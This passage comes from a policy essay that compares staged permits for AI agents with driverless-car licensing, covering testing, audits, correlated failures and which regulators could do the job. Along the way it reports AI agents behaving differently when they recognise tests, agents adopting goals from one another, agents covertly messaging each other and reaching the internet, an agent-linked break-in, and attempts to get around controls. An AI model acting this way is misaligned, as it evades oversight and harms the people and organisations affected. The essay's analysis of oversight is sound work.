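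A model that recognizes a simulation may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks that nothing it does there has consequences. AISI could not tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Whether recognition makes a model look better or worse, the regulator learns less about real use.

More realistic tests may help. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the rest of the conversation still carried traces of the original model, which affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

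Supervising the agent on real work is a better solution. In the retailer's shadow stage, the agent handles real requests, so it has no artificial scenario to detect. It might still notice later that a person approves every payment, and become less careful once approvals stop. Random audits could then reveal the change, if the agent can't tell which cases the auditors will choose. This difference is therefore a serious problem for a certificate based on an issuer's private tests, but less so for a permit based on supervised work with continued audits.

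### Copies that fail together

The calculations for cars and refunds mostly assume that errors are independent. But copies of one model share weaknesses, so an unusual input can make them all fail at once.

A single fault can also affect many vehicles at once, as Waymo's fleet-wide recall and the San Francisco outage showed. But Waymo's faults affect only its own cars, whereas thousands of businesses may use the same AI model for different jobs. If a software update made the refund agent pay twice at 500 retailers, each retailer might see only a few odd payments and assume the problem was limited to its own system.

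Agents can also spread a failure to other agents, whereas a Waymo that enters a closed lane does not cause other cars to follow it. In AISI's test, one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same problem, and later agents used what it had left behind. At OpenAI, agents adopted goals from one another.

A permit can address this by limiting how many copies run at once, keeping them from communicating unless the task requires it, and releasing updates to a few users before the rest. The DMV can already limit the size of a fleet. For agents, the limit should apply to all of a model's customers combined, and only the developer or a regulator can see enough of the model's use to enforce it.

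### Harm larger than a crash

Before these incidents, a former NHTSA adviser wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a language model might give you nonsense, while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast has weakened now that models can use tools. A car crash usually injures a few people at most, but California's complaint raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). None of the incidents described here caused harm on that scale.

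Staged permission relies on letting small failures happen and learning from them, so it is a bad method when the first failure could be a disaster. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per task of causing $1 billion in damage, which averages $1,000 per task. A company would have to run the agent on about 3 million tasks without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk was no higher. Few companies could do that before deployment, and an agent with a higher risk might cause the damage during the testing.

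Regulators could instead look at precursors, as the DMV did with closed freeway lanes. For an AI agent, a precursor might be a failed attempt to get around a control. But precursors show only the kinds of failure that have begun to appear.

A good record should therefore not be enough to remove human approval for actions that could cause very large and irreversible harm, so the vehicle precedent fails for those actions. It still works for the recoverable actions that Kang and colleagues had in mind, and most refunds are among them.

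### Models that change before the review ends

Waymo also updates its software often, and vehicle regulators have not fully worked out how to judge a new version when the record comes from an old one. The problem is harder with a general-purpose model, because an update meant to improve how it writes code may also change how it handles a customer's complaint.

A permit could cover one specific version of an agent and let it keep working while its successor goes through a shorter supervised stage. Developers would have to keep old versions available, which costs them money, and a security flaw might sometimes force a change before the review was complete. The permit would then have to allow less until the new version had its own record. These problems affect how permits should be designed, but the vehicle precedent still applies.

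AI may also help regulators review faster. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is developing an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report financial transactions. But this approach has limits. In the METR investigation, researchers had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

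### Who would do the DMV's job?

No agency in the United States reviews AI agents in general before companies release them. Four existing arrangements cover parts of the job.

| Who checks | Example | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | OpenAI's decisions on its own models | Before release and during use | It loses sales if it says no |
| An invited evaluator | METR at OpenAI | When the company agrees | It cannot demand access or stop a release |
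| An auditor required by state law | Illinois, from 2028 | Every year | Models can change several times between audits |
| A sector regulator | The FCA | When an agent does a regulated job | Its powers end at the edge of the sector |

A company knows its agents best and can stop them fastest, but what some employees know doesn't always reach the people who need it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand how significant this was. The White House accord that major AI companies signed in September is nonbinding, so it leaves them to approve their own agents.

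METR had unusually good access to OpenAI for an outsider. Its team spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of the work and could remove nonpublic information from the report. METR said the unexplained redactions did not matter to its conclusions.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a report on one incident might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next one. It said this concern affected its judgment while drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. Money is probably less of a constraint, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

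Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Its investigators would not need an invitation. It would not replace a licensing agency, because the NTSB can only recommend changes, and Arizona did not adopt the ones it proposed after the Tempe crash.

State laws create duties that a company cannot decline. Tam lists California's rules on publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents, New York's law taking effect in January 2027, and Illinois's annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois audits check whether a developer complies with its obligations, not whether a particular agent is ready to work without approval. A retailer that deploys the agent may fall outside these laws. Bills in Congress would add evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous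 systems, but none had become law by late November.

A sector regulator comes closest to the DMV because it judges the job being done. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reported that in November the FCA warned technology companies that calling themselves mere providers does not exempt them from needing authorization. The provider of an assistant that explains a family's spending might not need authorization, but it might if the assistant starts recommending loans. The FCA already regulates people and firms that do such work, so it can compare an agent with them.

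The UK's response to Muse, Meta's personal agent, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the data protection regulator. But according to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), no senior figure in government had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Loosemore fears that large technology companies will set the terms while the government waits. There was a similar gap in California, where neither of the two agencies took responsibility for the problem of blocked fire engines.

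Sector regulators are probably the best choice for permits tied to a job, such as lending or handling medical records, but a national body would have to judge whether a model can break into computers, because that ability matters in every sector. AISI already has much of the expertise to do this. AISI's incident shows that someone also needs to inspect such a body's safeguards.

### For and against a license

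Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as a driving exam may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. The public does understand exams, but a short driving test works for people partly because a person who can park and merge usually has the ordinary judgment that the examiner doesn't test. An agent may pass a difficult exam and still lack the judgment not to spend a stranger's tokens, so trust based on the exam alone could be misplaced.

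*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* argues on safety grounds for testing agents before release and setting stricter limits on their capacity to act in sensitive fields. A highly capable model could then work with narrow powers in a hospital, for example, and broader ones elsewhere.

Opponents of staged permits fear delay. Miller, whom Harvard Law School quotes on driverless cars, would let companies certify their own safety and make them pay for any harm. He cites Cruise as proof that one accident can put a careless company out of business. The example partly undercuts his argument, because regulators took Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit, without waiting for a damages claim.

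Liability is also harder to apply to agents. A pedestrian can usually identify the car that hit her. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in, and a smaller victim might never have found out who was responsible. A policy brief from interface proposes shifting responsibility toward developers as users have less control over their agents, much as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does for cars. That could work alongside a license, but it would still require records that link an action to an agent.

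Large companies may also turn licensing to their advantage. If a review costs $2 million, a company the size of OpenAI can easily afford it, but a ten-person rival may have to give up. Large companies can also supply the experts and data that regulators need to write the rules, and may steer regulators toward tests that suit their own products. The UK's Mills Review, which considered how AI might change retail finance, similarly cautioned that closer monitoring should not discourage innovation or competition.

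Regulators can reduce this risk by matching the review to the agent's powers. A small company could deploy an agent that pays refunds of up to $50 from a capped account with little more than internal sign-off and a duty to report serious errors, whoever built the model. An agent that can change hospital records or move large sums would need outside approval, even if its developer is a startup. Regulators could also publish the standards while keeping the test cases private, and pay for the tests with a levy based on revenue.

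The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) sets out the case for letting American states try different approaches to driverless cars, and the same case applies to AI agents. But Arizona, Texas and California each collect different data on these cars, so little can be learned from their experiments. States that license agents would learn more from one another if they first agreed on what counts as an incident.
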